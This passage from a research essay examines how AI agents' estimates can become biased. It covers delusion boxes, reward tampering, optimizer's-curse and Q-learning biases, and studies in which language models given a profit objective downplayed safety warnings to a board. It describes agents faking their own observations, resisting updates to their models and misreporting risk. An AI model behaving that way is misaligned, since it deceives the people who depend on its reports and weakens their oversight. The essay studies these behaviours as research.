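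Wentworth proposes instead that motivated reasoning was never useful. In this account, humans recently evolved a long-range planner on top of an older one that seeks immediate satisfaction. The older planner searches for any output that will get the rest of the brain to do something pleasant now, including excuses that satisfy the new planner. Evolution hasn't had time to fix the problem. Byrnes doubts the timing because nobody knows whether dogs or mice also reason this way. Another reader objected that gamblers get no immediate benefit from expecting to win the lottery, unless the belief itself is pleasant.

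A third commenter suggested that the brain plans by assuming success and inferring what led to it, but doesn't reliably separate what it controls from what it doesn't. Someone who wants both to stay up and to feel fresh tomorrow then lowers their estimate of how likely a late night is to leave them tired, as though they could choose it. The same error made a 1% jackpot look almost certain in control as inference.

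If self-deception evolved for persuasion, it would be no use to an AI system without an audience, but a language model tuned on people's ratings has one. If Wentworth or Byrnes is right, self-deception could appear in any system where one part searches for thoughts that another part will approve. Their evidence is mostly everyday experience, which suggests that this happens in people but can't show how often it happens in trained networks.

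### Agents that alter their inputs or their beliefs

An agent might also interfere with its own evidence on purpose. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They consider four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. The reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. If it could expect half the maximum without the box, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that would show its goal achieved, if that is quicker than achieving it. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the outside world.

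Despite the name, agents that use a delusion box needn't believe anything false. Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world. It knows that it wrote the reward signal and doesn't care, because its designers defined its goal in terms of that signal. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do cut themselves off from the evidence. The prediction-seeking agent shows that training for accurate prediction is safest when the predictor can't choose its own data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed adding delusion boxes to the environments of ordinary reinforcement learning agents to see how they behave.

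*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* sets out Bill Hibbard's remedy, which is to define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants diamonds then gains nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera, because its model records that the diamond is only a picture. But its reward now depends on its beliefs, so it might want to change them.

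Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the planning agents they study have no motive to distort their own beliefs, because these agents judge each plan by their current beliefs about what would happen. If an agent whose goal is to collect diamonds could instead rewrite its memory so that it would later believe it had collected more, it would still collect diamonds, because its current model predicts that only this plan produces them. The argument fails for an agent that scores plans by what it would later believe, and Everitt and colleagues say the question is subtler for agents that learn without a model.

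They also describe why an agent might resist accurate updates. If an agent's reward function reads its beliefs in a fixed format, retraining the world model could change that format and so change what the agent pursues. An agent that anticipates this may try to keep its old model.

Within a single agent, the policy can still exploit the world model. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that find plans that have high predicted reward but fail in reality because they rely on the model's mistakes. The agent as a whole gains nothing from this, but training rewards the policy according to the model's predictions. This resembles Wentworth's picture of one planner fooling another. Exploiting the model usually makes the agent ineffective, so engineers are likely to notice.

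The discussion above concerns what an agent would choose to do. In the threshold example, however, reward training changed the controller's estimates directly, without the controller choosing to believe anything false. An agent with no motive to tamper with its beliefs has no special protection against this.

### Whether usefulness leads to truth

The simplest argument against distortion is that false beliefs harm the agent that holds them. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while drying its hair. But some psychologists argue that evolution selects only for results, so it favours useful perception over accurate perception. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes simulations by Mark, Marion and Hoffman in which agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to the actual distribution of resources.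 According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), Prakash and colleagues later proved a "fitness beats truth" result in a model where the payoff-driven animal always drives its truth-seeking rival to extinction.

The truth-seeking animal in that proof is handicapped because it acts only on the most likely state of the world. A controller built this way would treat a machine with a 0.4 chance of a fault as sound and leave it running, while a payoff-driven controller would stop it. But a controller that kept the full estimate of 0.4 and then weighed the payoffs would also stop it. The handicap comes from discarding uncertainty before the decision, and an agent can keep its estimates separate from its goals without doing that.

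*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* also disputes the conclusion that all perception puts fitness before truth, arguing that vision needs accurate models of the surroundings. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* found that perceiving the relevant features accurately was an advantage in its simulated games. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* defends the opposite view, replying that even physical measurements rely on human perception and concepts, so agreement between measurement and perception doesn't prove that either matches reality. This doubt goes deeper than the question of bias, because whether a 0.4 forecast of a fault is too high depends only on how often faults follow such forecasts.

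Berke and colleagues gave a more direct reply in a 2022 paper that *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites. They argued that if an agent's goals change but its perceptual system doesn't, that system must represent the world accurately. A person may want a stick for a fire and later for self-defence, but the stick looks the same both times. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between payoff-driven and accurate perception shrank as the number of independent goals grew.

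For example, suppose a pool contains 10, 40, 60 or 90 litres of water, and an animal can drink safely only at 40 or 60. To drink, it just needs to tell "good" amounts from "bad" ones. If it also wants to bathe, which takes at least 60 litres, it has to tell all four amounts apart, because at 10 it can do neither, at 40 it can only drink, at 60 it can do both, and at 90 it can only bathe. Similarly, Vakalis's world models recovered one more hidden quantity for each independent prediction added to the training target.

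This example concerns missing distinctions, but the argument can also apply to biased estimates. Suppose the controller also uses its estimate to decide whether to order a replacement part, again at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and ordering is worthwhile only when the true chance is above 0.6. To stop the machine at the right times, the estimate must be above 0.5 when the true chance is 0.4. To order correctly, it must be below 0.5 when the true chance is 0.55. No estimate that rises with the true chance can do both. Reward training would have to compromise, and designers would have a strong reason to let it adjust the rules instead.

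Extra goals don't help if they all favour the same error. If ordering were also worthwhile above 0.3, the second rule would double the pressure to exaggerate. The argument also depends on one estimate serving every goal. A large network that receives its goal as an input could learn a different estimate for each goal, and would then lose the protection Berke and colleagues describe.

### Conditions that favour distortion

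Training can distort a world model only if reward can change the model's estimates and a false estimate earns at least as much reward as a true one. The second condition can hold when the agent's decision rule is fixed, or when a person rewards hopeful forecasts before anyone knows how they turned out. The risk grows when prediction training stops early or carries little weight, when the agent can avoid evidence that would correct its estimates, and when the same error helps it achieve all its goals.

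An agent that plays thousands of short games, keeps training its model on the results and can adjust its own decisions is therefore unlikely to become wishful. Reward-tuned language models are at greater risk because their main prediction training usually ends before the tuning begins, and the reward may depend on a judgement of the answer instead of on later events. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models produced more and more rationalizing arguments as reward training went on. But a model can also earn reward for a hopeful answer by changing only what it reports, and if that earns as much reward, training need not change its estimate.

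## Telling a motivated estimate from other explanations

If the founder puts her chance of success at 80% when the public statistics suggest 50%, her wishes are only one possible cause. An agent can also look wishful because of chance errors, unusual tastes, or a sensible response to a situation where one kind of mistake does more harm than another. With some of these causes, the error even changes direction when the agent's goals change.

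### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

Suppose the founder compares five business ideas, each with a true 50% chance of lasting five years. Her estimates are unbiased, with independent, bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She picks the idea with the highest estimate. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so her estimate for the idea she picks averages about 62%. That is above her break-even point of 56%, so she will often go ahead even though her wishes haven't affected her estimates.

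Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the problem grows with the number of options. The highest estimate among three equally good options is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest among 30 by about two.

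The direction of the error depends on the goal, even when no one changes the estimates. If five suppliers charge the same price, a buyer who picks the one with the lowest of five noisy cost estimates will underestimate what she has to pay. An investor who wants the supplier with the highest prices will pick the highest estimate from the same list and overestimate that supplier's revenue.

A fresh estimate of the chosen option can test this explanation, provided its errors are independent of the first estimate's. In the founder's case, the new estimate would average 50% if the curse were the only cause of error. If her wishes had inflated the first estimate, they would probably inflate the second too. Her estimates for the four ideas she rejected also help, because the curse alone would leave the average of all five at 50%.

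Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway back towards the average. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and an average value of 0, the option with the highest estimate out of five has, on average, an estimated value of 1.64 but a true value of 0.82.

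The correction can also change which option is chosen. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined a box with an exact label of 50 coins and nine boxes with very unreliable labels, the highest of which was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so anyone who trusted the highest label would get five fewer coins than by choosing the exactly labeled box. Another reader objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and a bad prior could indeed introduce its own errors.

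### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. When an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The founder relies on such an estimate once, but Q-learning uses it to update the value of the previous state, which then inflates the values of earlier states. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) treats this "maximization bias" as another name for the optimizer's curse.

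van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors from any source can produce the bias. If five actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by 0.67 on average. They also compared the estimates of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, with the rewards it went on to collect in Atari games. DQN was consistently too optimistic, sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell once the overestimation began.

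Maximization bias can leave an agent too optimistic about options it seems to know well, unlike the deliberate optimism in reward-biased learning. Overestimating every action by the same amount wouldn't change the agent's choice, but in practice the errors are uneven, so they can change which action looks best.

The usual remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates trained on different experience. One set picks the action, and the other estimates its value. If five options are each worth 0, the second set's estimate of the chosen option averages 0 instead of 1.16, because its errors did not affect the choice.

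This method can instead underestimate the best action's value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimate averages 0.76, because the worse action has the higher estimate in the first set 24% of the time. That average is below the best action's value of 1, though it matches the average value of the actions picked.

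The two sets of estimates also need independent errors. Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, uses an older copy of the same network as its second set. This reduced overestimation and improved scores, but Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the two copies share many errors. They trained two sets of estimates on separate samples of experience, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes another method, which averages several value functions before taking the maximum. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the noise, and the best of the five worthless options would then appear to be worth 0.58.

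### Plans that exploit a model's errors

An agent that tries out many plans in a learned world model can find the model's mistakes, because the plans that benefit from errors look best. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation and describes it as the central vulnerability of learning with a world model. Even if the model's errors are pessimistic as often as optimistic, the agent tends to favor plans with optimistic errors because they look better.

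*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. Suppose a coast road really takes 30 minutes and a tunnel takes 40, but a navigation model predicts 35 for the road and 28 for the tunnel. The model is exploitable, because a driver who trusts it will take the slower route. A model that underestimated both times by five minutes would be optimistic but not exploitable in this sense.

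The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, such as every small variation on some policy. Any model that ranks these policies differently from reality must reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it rates them all the same. The result counts even harmless reversals. If we ignore small ones, the agent can plan ahead up to a "safe horizon" without risking a serious reversal.

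Comparing predicted with actual rewards can detect overestimation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between the two on a task that involves swinging up a two-link pendulum, in ten test runs for each of three trained agents. It suggests that planning only a few steps ahead and replanning at every step may have helped. A large difference could have meant that the model was biased, or that the planner had picked plans whose rewards the model happened to overestimate. Engineers can distinguish these causes by testing the model on plans the agent did not choose. If the model's errors average zero on randomly chosen plans and are favourable only on the agent's own, the overestimate comes from the planner's search. A model that training had biased towards reward would tend to overestimate the rewards of other plans too.

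### When errors in one direction cost more

An operator has to order spare parts for the year. She thinks she is equally likely to need more or fewer than 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Each part she is short costs her four times as much as each part left over. How many should she order?

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that she will need no more than $r$ parts. Ordering slightly more than $r$ saves 4 units of cost with probability $1 - F(r)$ and wastes 1 unit with probability $F(r)$. She should keep increasing the order until

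$$4\,(1 - F(r)) = F(r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(r) = 0.8.$$

If missing parts cost four times as much as leftover ones, a buyer should order the 80th percentile of what she might need. That is about 108 parts if her uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. If leftover parts cost four times as much as missing ones, she should order the 20th percentile, about 92. Her order changes with the costs, although her belief about demand is the same.

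Her order of 108 parts could reflect caution or a biased belief, though anyone who takes 108 to be her best guess will think she is biased. Asking her how likely she is to need more than 108 parts shows which it is. If she says 20%, her belief is fair and her order is cautious, but if she says 50%, her belief is too high. Past orders can also help, since demand should exceed a well-chosen order about one year in five.

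A machine learning system may have no best guess separate from the number it outputs. If engineers train it only to give a number, and penalize underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates, it will learn to output the 80th percentile without necessarily representing the median. The system is unbiased at the task it was trained for, but a user who doesn't know about the penalty will misread its answers. In the previous section's controller, by contrast, uneven penalties distorted the estimate itself.

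### Preferences that look like beliefs

A wishful gambler and an unbiased one who likes risk can make identical choices, as we saw with the exponential tilt. The same problem arises more generally in a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the theory defines preferences over propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a utility $V(A)$, the utility the person expects if $A$ is true.

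In this theory, the same preferences also fit a different set of probabilities and utilities:

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(cV(A) + d), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A) + b}{cV(A) + d}.$$

The constants must satisfy $ad - bc > 0$, and $cV + d$ must be positive for every proposition. We also choose $c$ and $d$ so that the probabilities total one. The new probabilities follow the usual rules because $P$ and the product $PV$ are additive over propositions that can't both be true, and so is any weighted sum of the two. The new utilities keep the old order because $V'$ rises with $V$.

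Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a traveller choosing between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller thinks all four combinations of path and world are equally likely. The table applies the formulas with $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$.

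| Path and destination | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Right, bandits | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |
| Left, swamp | 25% | −0.5 | 18.75% | −0.67 |
| Right, village | 25% | 0.5 | 31.25% | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. With the new ones, they are worth 0.22 and −0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller is now an optimist, who gives the left path a 67% chance of leading somewhere good and the right path a 71% chance. The traveller also dreads the bandits twice as much, which exactly offsets the optimism and leaves every preference the same.

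The new description is odd because the traveller's choice of path has become evidence about which world the traveller is in. Leonard Savage's better-known theory of choice avoids this by giving each state of the world a probability that doesn't depend on what the person does. Demski thinks such axioms rule out the ambiguity by "cheating". One of his readers replied that beliefs have their own rules, which we can use to define probabilities before we consider preferences.

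The reader's reply fits how we judge forecasts. If the path taken is unrelated to which world it is, each path will lead somewhere good half the time, and a forecast of 67% will be wrong. The ambiguity therefore limits what we can learn from preferences alone, but we can still learn from the record. According to *subjective naturalism in decision theory*, the probabilities also become unique if utility is unbounded or if we know which propositions the person considers more likely. With no upper or lower limit on utility, any $c$ other than zero would make some probabilities negative. We can find out which propositions a person considers more likely by asking, as long as we can trust the answers.

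### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person wants from what they do. They usually assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. This assumption fails if wishes have biased their beliefs. Suppose an observer sees the founder go ahead and assumes she knows her true chance of success is 50%. Since she would lose $100,000 if she failed, the observer infers that success is worth more than $100,000 to her. It is actually worth $80,000. The observer overestimated how much she wanted success by missing that she went ahead because she believed her chance was 80%.

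*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a goal combined with a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. The paper shows that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. So the founder might want to succeed and be too hopeful, or she might want to fail and be bad at bringing that about. Observing her in more situations wouldn't settle which is true, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

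Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same complexity. In that explanation, the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. In even simpler explanations, she wants nothing, or her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Even an observer who asks her what she wants has to assume that her answer is mostly honest.

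With the right assumptions, biased behaviour can be very informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases and tested how well an observer could infer their goals. Their optimists believe transition probabilities of the form

$$P_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\omega\,(r + \gamma V(s'))},$$

which is an exponential tilt towards reward and future value. In one task, the person stands on slippery ice near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to get the larger reward, and so reveals the preference.

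In simulations, an observer who knew the type and strength of an agent's optimism often inferred its goals better than if the agent had been rational. But an observer who wrongly assumed that a biased agent was rational apart from random mistakes could do worse than one who ignored its behaviour altogether. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than those who made that assumption. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can check an inference about a real person's goals against the truth, so their results don't show which biases to assume for real people.

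It helps to start with a goal the observer already knows. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) assigned people goals in navigation tasks, measured how reliably they pursued them, and used the result to interpret behaviour whose goals were unknown. They found that overestimating people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it, because an observer who overestimates it treats mistakes as deliberate choices. Their method measures how reliable people are, but not whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. People may also care too little about an assigned goal to show the wishful thinking that affects how they pursue their own goals.

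### Reversing the payoff

The most direct test for a motivated estimate is to keep the evidence fixed and change which outcome the agent wants. With people, experimenters need two groups, because one person would remember her first answer. With software, they can run two copies of the same program on the same data. If the copy that gains from a fault estimates a 30% chance of one and the copy that loses estimates 15%, the payoff has changed the estimate.

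Both copies must answer the same factual question. If each reports the value of the option it chose, the optimizer's curse can make both look optimistic. The question should also ask for a probability instead of a recommended action or a single "safe" number, because swapping which error is worse would legitimately change those. If the copies gather their own evidence, the gap between their answers might come from what they looked for, so each would also need to judge the other's evidence.

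Adding a copy with nothing at stake shows which payoff moves the answer. If it answers 15%, the same as the copy that loses from a fault, then the potential loss seems to have no effect, and the whole shift comes from the copy that gains. Comparing gains with losses of the same size also helps to separate the effect of desire from that of attention, as in the card experiments.

A gap between the two copies' answers shows that the payoff changed the answer, but not whether it changed the estimate or only the report. If there is no gap, the estimates could still be wrong, because both copies could share the same error. They could also share a bias that arose earlier. For example, if past training made a forecaster too hopeful about a machine, a new payoff may not change that.

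### Paying for accuracy

Under a suitable payment rule, people do best financially by reporting what they believe. For example, an investor could fine the founder 100 dollars times $(q - x)^2$, where $q$ is her stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the company survives and 0 if it fails. If she believes the chance of survival is 50%, reporting 50% costs her 25 dollars on average and reporting 80% costs her 34. If her forecast drops to 50% once the fine applies, she was probably exaggerating or hadn't thought carefully about her answer.

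If her forecast stays at 80%, she may believe it, or the payment may be too small to change what she reports. An honest forecast saves her only 9 dollars, while the higher one is worth 1,000 dollars to her if it raises her chance of a 100,000-dollar investment by one percentage point. She may also dislike betting against herself, which could be a problem in the card experiments too.

A bias that disappears when accuracy is rewarded may still have been in her estimate. People may be able to correct a wishful belief when they have a reason to be accurate, as some of Engelmann and colleagues' participants did when they could look at the evidence for longer. For a machine learning system, the closest equivalent is to reward accuracy in training, but this changes the system being tested. If its forecasts then improve, it could have learned either to form better estimates or to report the ones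 it already had.

### Reusing the estimate for another goal

If an estimate is biased, using it for another purpose should lead to mistakes, as when the manager in the previous section used the controller's estimates to order parts. Engineers can test an agent that has a separate world model by freezing the model and training a new policy on it for a different goal. If the new policy fails because the model wrongly predicts results that suited the old goal, the old goal is likely to have biased the model. The policy may also fail because the model never tracked facts that the new goal needs, so engineers need to check whether the errors lean toward results that suited the old goal.

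The test works only if the bias outlasts the goal that produced it. The gambler from the section on economic models had an even chance of winning 1.8. She can now tie a small extra prize either to her gamble or to a separate draw with a 70% chance of success. If she is wishful, she puts her chance of winning at 86% and chooses her gamble. An unbiased gambler with the matching taste for risk makes the same choice, because her utility curves upwards, so extra money is worth most to her when she has already won.

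The experimenter could cancel the original gamble first but still use its result to decide the prize. The unbiased gambler would then choose the 70% draw. The wishful gambler would also choose it if her belief returned to 50% once she had nothing else at stake, but not if her inflated belief persisted. An agent that forms a new biased estimate for each goal could pass this test every time, and reversing the payoff would detect it better.

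### Checking calibration by desirability

When researchers can't change an agent's goals, they can sort its past forecasts by whether it wanted the outcome. Suppose a company gives each of 200 events a 60% probability. Of the 100 it hoped for, 50 happen, and of the 100 it feared, 70 happen. The company overestimated the probability of the events it wanted by 10 percentage points and underestimated the probability of those it feared by the same amount. Without sorting, its forecasts would look perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 events, or 60%, happened.

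This test uses real stakes, which experiments often can't match, but it needs many forecasts with known results. In the example, the 20-point difference between the two groups is about three times the standard error. With only ten forecasts in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

The pattern also doesn't prove that desire caused the errors. The company may have less information about the events it wants, or it may record forecasts only for projects it chose because they looked good. Including rejected projects helps when someone else carries them out and their results become known. The company's own efforts to bring about an outcome can also hide an inflated forecast.

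### Comparing internal estimates with reports

The investor has to infer the founder's estimate from her private decisions, but an engineer may be able to read a program's estimate directly. If the program holds two estimates, like the reward-biased agent that stored an estimate of 25% for a slot machine but acted on 74%, the engineer also has to establish which one guides its decisions.

Researchers can look for a neural network's estimate by training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the network's internal activations, but what the probe finds may have no effect on what the network does. Comparing the internal number that the probe finds with the network's answer is more useful if researchers also reverse the payoff. If the answer changes while the internal number stays the same and continues to guide other decisions, the bias is probably in the report. If both change,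 the estimate may be biased, or the probe might have picked up the answer that the network was preparing to give. Researchers can investigate this by altering the internal number and checking whether the network's other decisions change too.

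## Language models whose judgements shift with the goal they are given

Researchers can change a language model's goal while keeping the evidence fixed by rewriting one paragraph of its instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models this way. Adding a goal changed what the models recommended and how serious they said a danger was. It is harder to establish whether the goal also changed their actual estimate of the danger.

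### A profit objective and an ambiguous warning

Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of household cleaning products and reported to the finance chief and the board. It read one document containing a possible warning and an in-house expert's reassurance. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was below the company's threshold of five for telling the board. In another, the third shift worked 20% of the hours but had seven of the 12 near-misses, which the safety manager attributed to that shift's good reporting habits. In the last, a bathroom cleaning product's mean eye-irritation score was exactly at the cutoff for a stricter classification, but its median score was below it.

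Reasonable reviewers could disagree about these documents. If accidents happened at random, at the average rate for the three quarters, about one quarter in five would have four or more accidents. Luck is a poor explanation for the near-misses, but a shift that reports more of its near-misses would look the same as a more dangerous shift.

In a third of the trials, the model received no objective. In another third, it received an extra paragraph stating that its primary objective was to maximize profitability and that it would be judged on avoiding two mistakes, raising routine matters and missing material risks. The remaining trials used a longer version that explained the consequences of both mistakes. With eight models, three documents and 50 repetitions of each combination, this made 3,600 trials. The model was never instructed to play down risks.

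A panel of three language models, including one of the eight being tested, then classified the answers. With the profit objective, dismissive answers, which accepted the expert's reassurance and raised no concern, became 6.8 percentage points more common. Recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the costs on both sides reduced the effects only a little. Dismissive answers still rose by 5.4 points, and recommendations to alert the board still fell to 66.0%. When the panel scored the answers again without seeing the models' reasoning, the rise in dismissive answers was 6.7 points. A further test used four models and covered other industries, from hospitals to telecoms. Dismissive answers rose by 12 points on average, though the increase was statistically clear in only two of the five industries.

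The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Dismissive answers rose by 20.7 points for o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1, and these three accounted for most of the average effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B barely changed. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how any other model would behave, especially as all eight date from 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones.

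### Which objectives have the effect

The profit paragraph also warned against raising routine matters, which could by itself have made the models raise fewer concerns. A further experiment therefore left out that warning and compared several objectives on four models, with 360 trials for each.

| Objective | Change in dismissive answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 |
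| Maximize growth | +9.7 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The first four changes are statistically significant, and the next three narrowly miss the usual standard. The safety objective made no detectable difference.

In So's view, this is evidence that the models were not just following instructions, because an obedient model should have become more cautious when its objective was safety. But motivated reasoning does not easily explain the result either, since a model that leaned towards whatever conclusion suited its goal should also have exaggerated the risks when that goal was safety. Both effects may be missing because the company policies in every version told the model to alert the board to worrying safety trends. A model with no other objective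 may therefore already have treated the document as a safety question, in which case telling it to care about safety would add little.

The phrases "sound business judgement" and "reasonable diligence" don't name a desired outcome, yet they shifted the answers almost as much as profit did. Business language of any kind may lead a model to answer as a manager would, and managers often trust their own experts. This change of role would explain the shift without attributing desires to the model. Adding safety to the profit objective didn't remove the effect, which also fits this explanation.

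A board that relies on the model has a problem either way. One argument is that companies will give such instructions without intending or wanting this result, and that calling it obedience doesn't make it harmless. This is a good argument about how to deploy models, but it doesn't establish what happened to their estimates. The experiment also doesn't show which answers were wrong. The factory is fictional, so there is no record of later accidents to compare them with, and the models may have been too cautious before they received the profit objective.

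### Whether the objective changed what the models perceived

According to So, the profit objective changes what models "perceive" as well as what they report. Each model also had to rate the severity of what it found as high, medium or low, and the main evidence is that these ratings fell when the model had a profit objective. Without the objective, 0.3% of ratings were "low", and that share rose under both versions of the objective. If the objective had only made the models less willing to act, So reasons, they would have rated the same facts as equally severe.

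However, a severity rating is itself a report, and it depends on the cut-offs the model uses to choose between the three labels. Suppose a model puts the chance of a serious accident in the next year at 10%. If telling it to maximize profit raises its cut-off for "high" from 8% to 12% but leaves its estimate unchanged, its rating will drop from high to medium.

The instructions also didn't define severity, so a model with a profit objective could reasonably have rated severity for the business instead of harm to workers. The models also gave the rating and the recommendation in the same answer, after reasoning about the whole document. A model that had already reached a recommendation not to alert the board had a reason to give a matching rating, much as the students in the basketball study may have wanted their choices to agree with their predictions.

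Because of the ambiguity about severity, So treats the recommendation to alert the board as the more reliable measure. It is a more reliable measure of what the model does, but weaker evidence of how the model perceives the situation, because a recommendation, like the operator's order for spare parts, depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the facts.

The models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of their reasoning traces, the text they write before answering, and the objective didn't change that figure. This rules out that they overlooked the danger. However, a model can acknowledge a risk and still underestimate it, so the traces don't show that the estimates stayed the same and don't contradict So's claim.

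The use of financial arguments did change. Without an objective, 56.0% of traces contained financial arguments for raising the concern, such as that legal liability costs far more than an investigation. With the profit objective, this fell to 46.1%, while the share containing financial arguments for dismissing the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. This looks like motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll found that training a model with rewards that conflict with its later instructions also increased motivated reasoning.

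A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though, and the answer may not follow from the trace. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told AI judges that an expert had already reached a particular verdict on the work they were checking. When this led Claude judges to change a correct verdict, they had usually investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The false claim didn't give the judges a goal, so it doesn't test for motivated beliefs, but it does show that a model's final answer can differ from a conclusion it has just written down.

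In a small follow-up, So had some models reason for longer. For o4-mini, the effect of the profit objective fell from about 20 points to 3. From this, So suggests that the objective works through a quick association, which further thought can override. If the model had been using its reasoning to build excuses, more reasoning might have produced better excuses and a larger effect. This evidence is weak, because there were only ten trials for each combination.

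Near the end of the paper, So makes a more modest claim, that the objective alters "how the model represents that world to those who rely on it". The experiment supports this claim well. The claim about perception would need other evidence, such as results from the previous section's tests that separate an estimate from a report, or measurements of the models' internal activations.

### Experiments designed for people

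Much human motivated reasoning comes from loyalty to a group. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on people's political opinions, without assigning them any identity. In one experiment, people had read about a 2007 US energy law, and some had learned which party supported it. Telling people they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved their opinions towards their party's position. The other experiments covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

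Pate and colleagues used rank correlations to check whether the models' average answers varied across the experimental conditions in the same pattern as people's. A rank correlation is 1 if the two sets of averages put the conditions in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. No model showed a strong positive correlation in any experiment. Three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

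The other 18 couldn't be calculated because the model gave too few usable answers in at least one condition. Models also failed to answer more often in some conditions than in others, so the missing answers weren't a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered too rarely to be included in any of the four experiments.

The two studies test different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with So's. A person who has to justify her party affiliation probably wants to agree with her party, but the same cue gives no such goal to a model with no assigned identity, because it has no party. The models in So's study did have a goal. The political experiments also measured the models' support for a policy, not their estimates of a fact. Only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were tested in both studies. Both barely responded to So's profit objective, and between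 them they gave enough answers for only one of the eight possible comparisons with people.

The replication counts against a simple form of the imitation theory, in which models reproduce human biases whenever a familiar cue appears. It doesn't settle whether they do so when they play a particular person. A 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, which Pate and colleagues cite, found that models showed human-like motivated reasoning when assigned a persona. But when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic descriptions in one of the four experiments, those models' answers still didn't match people's.

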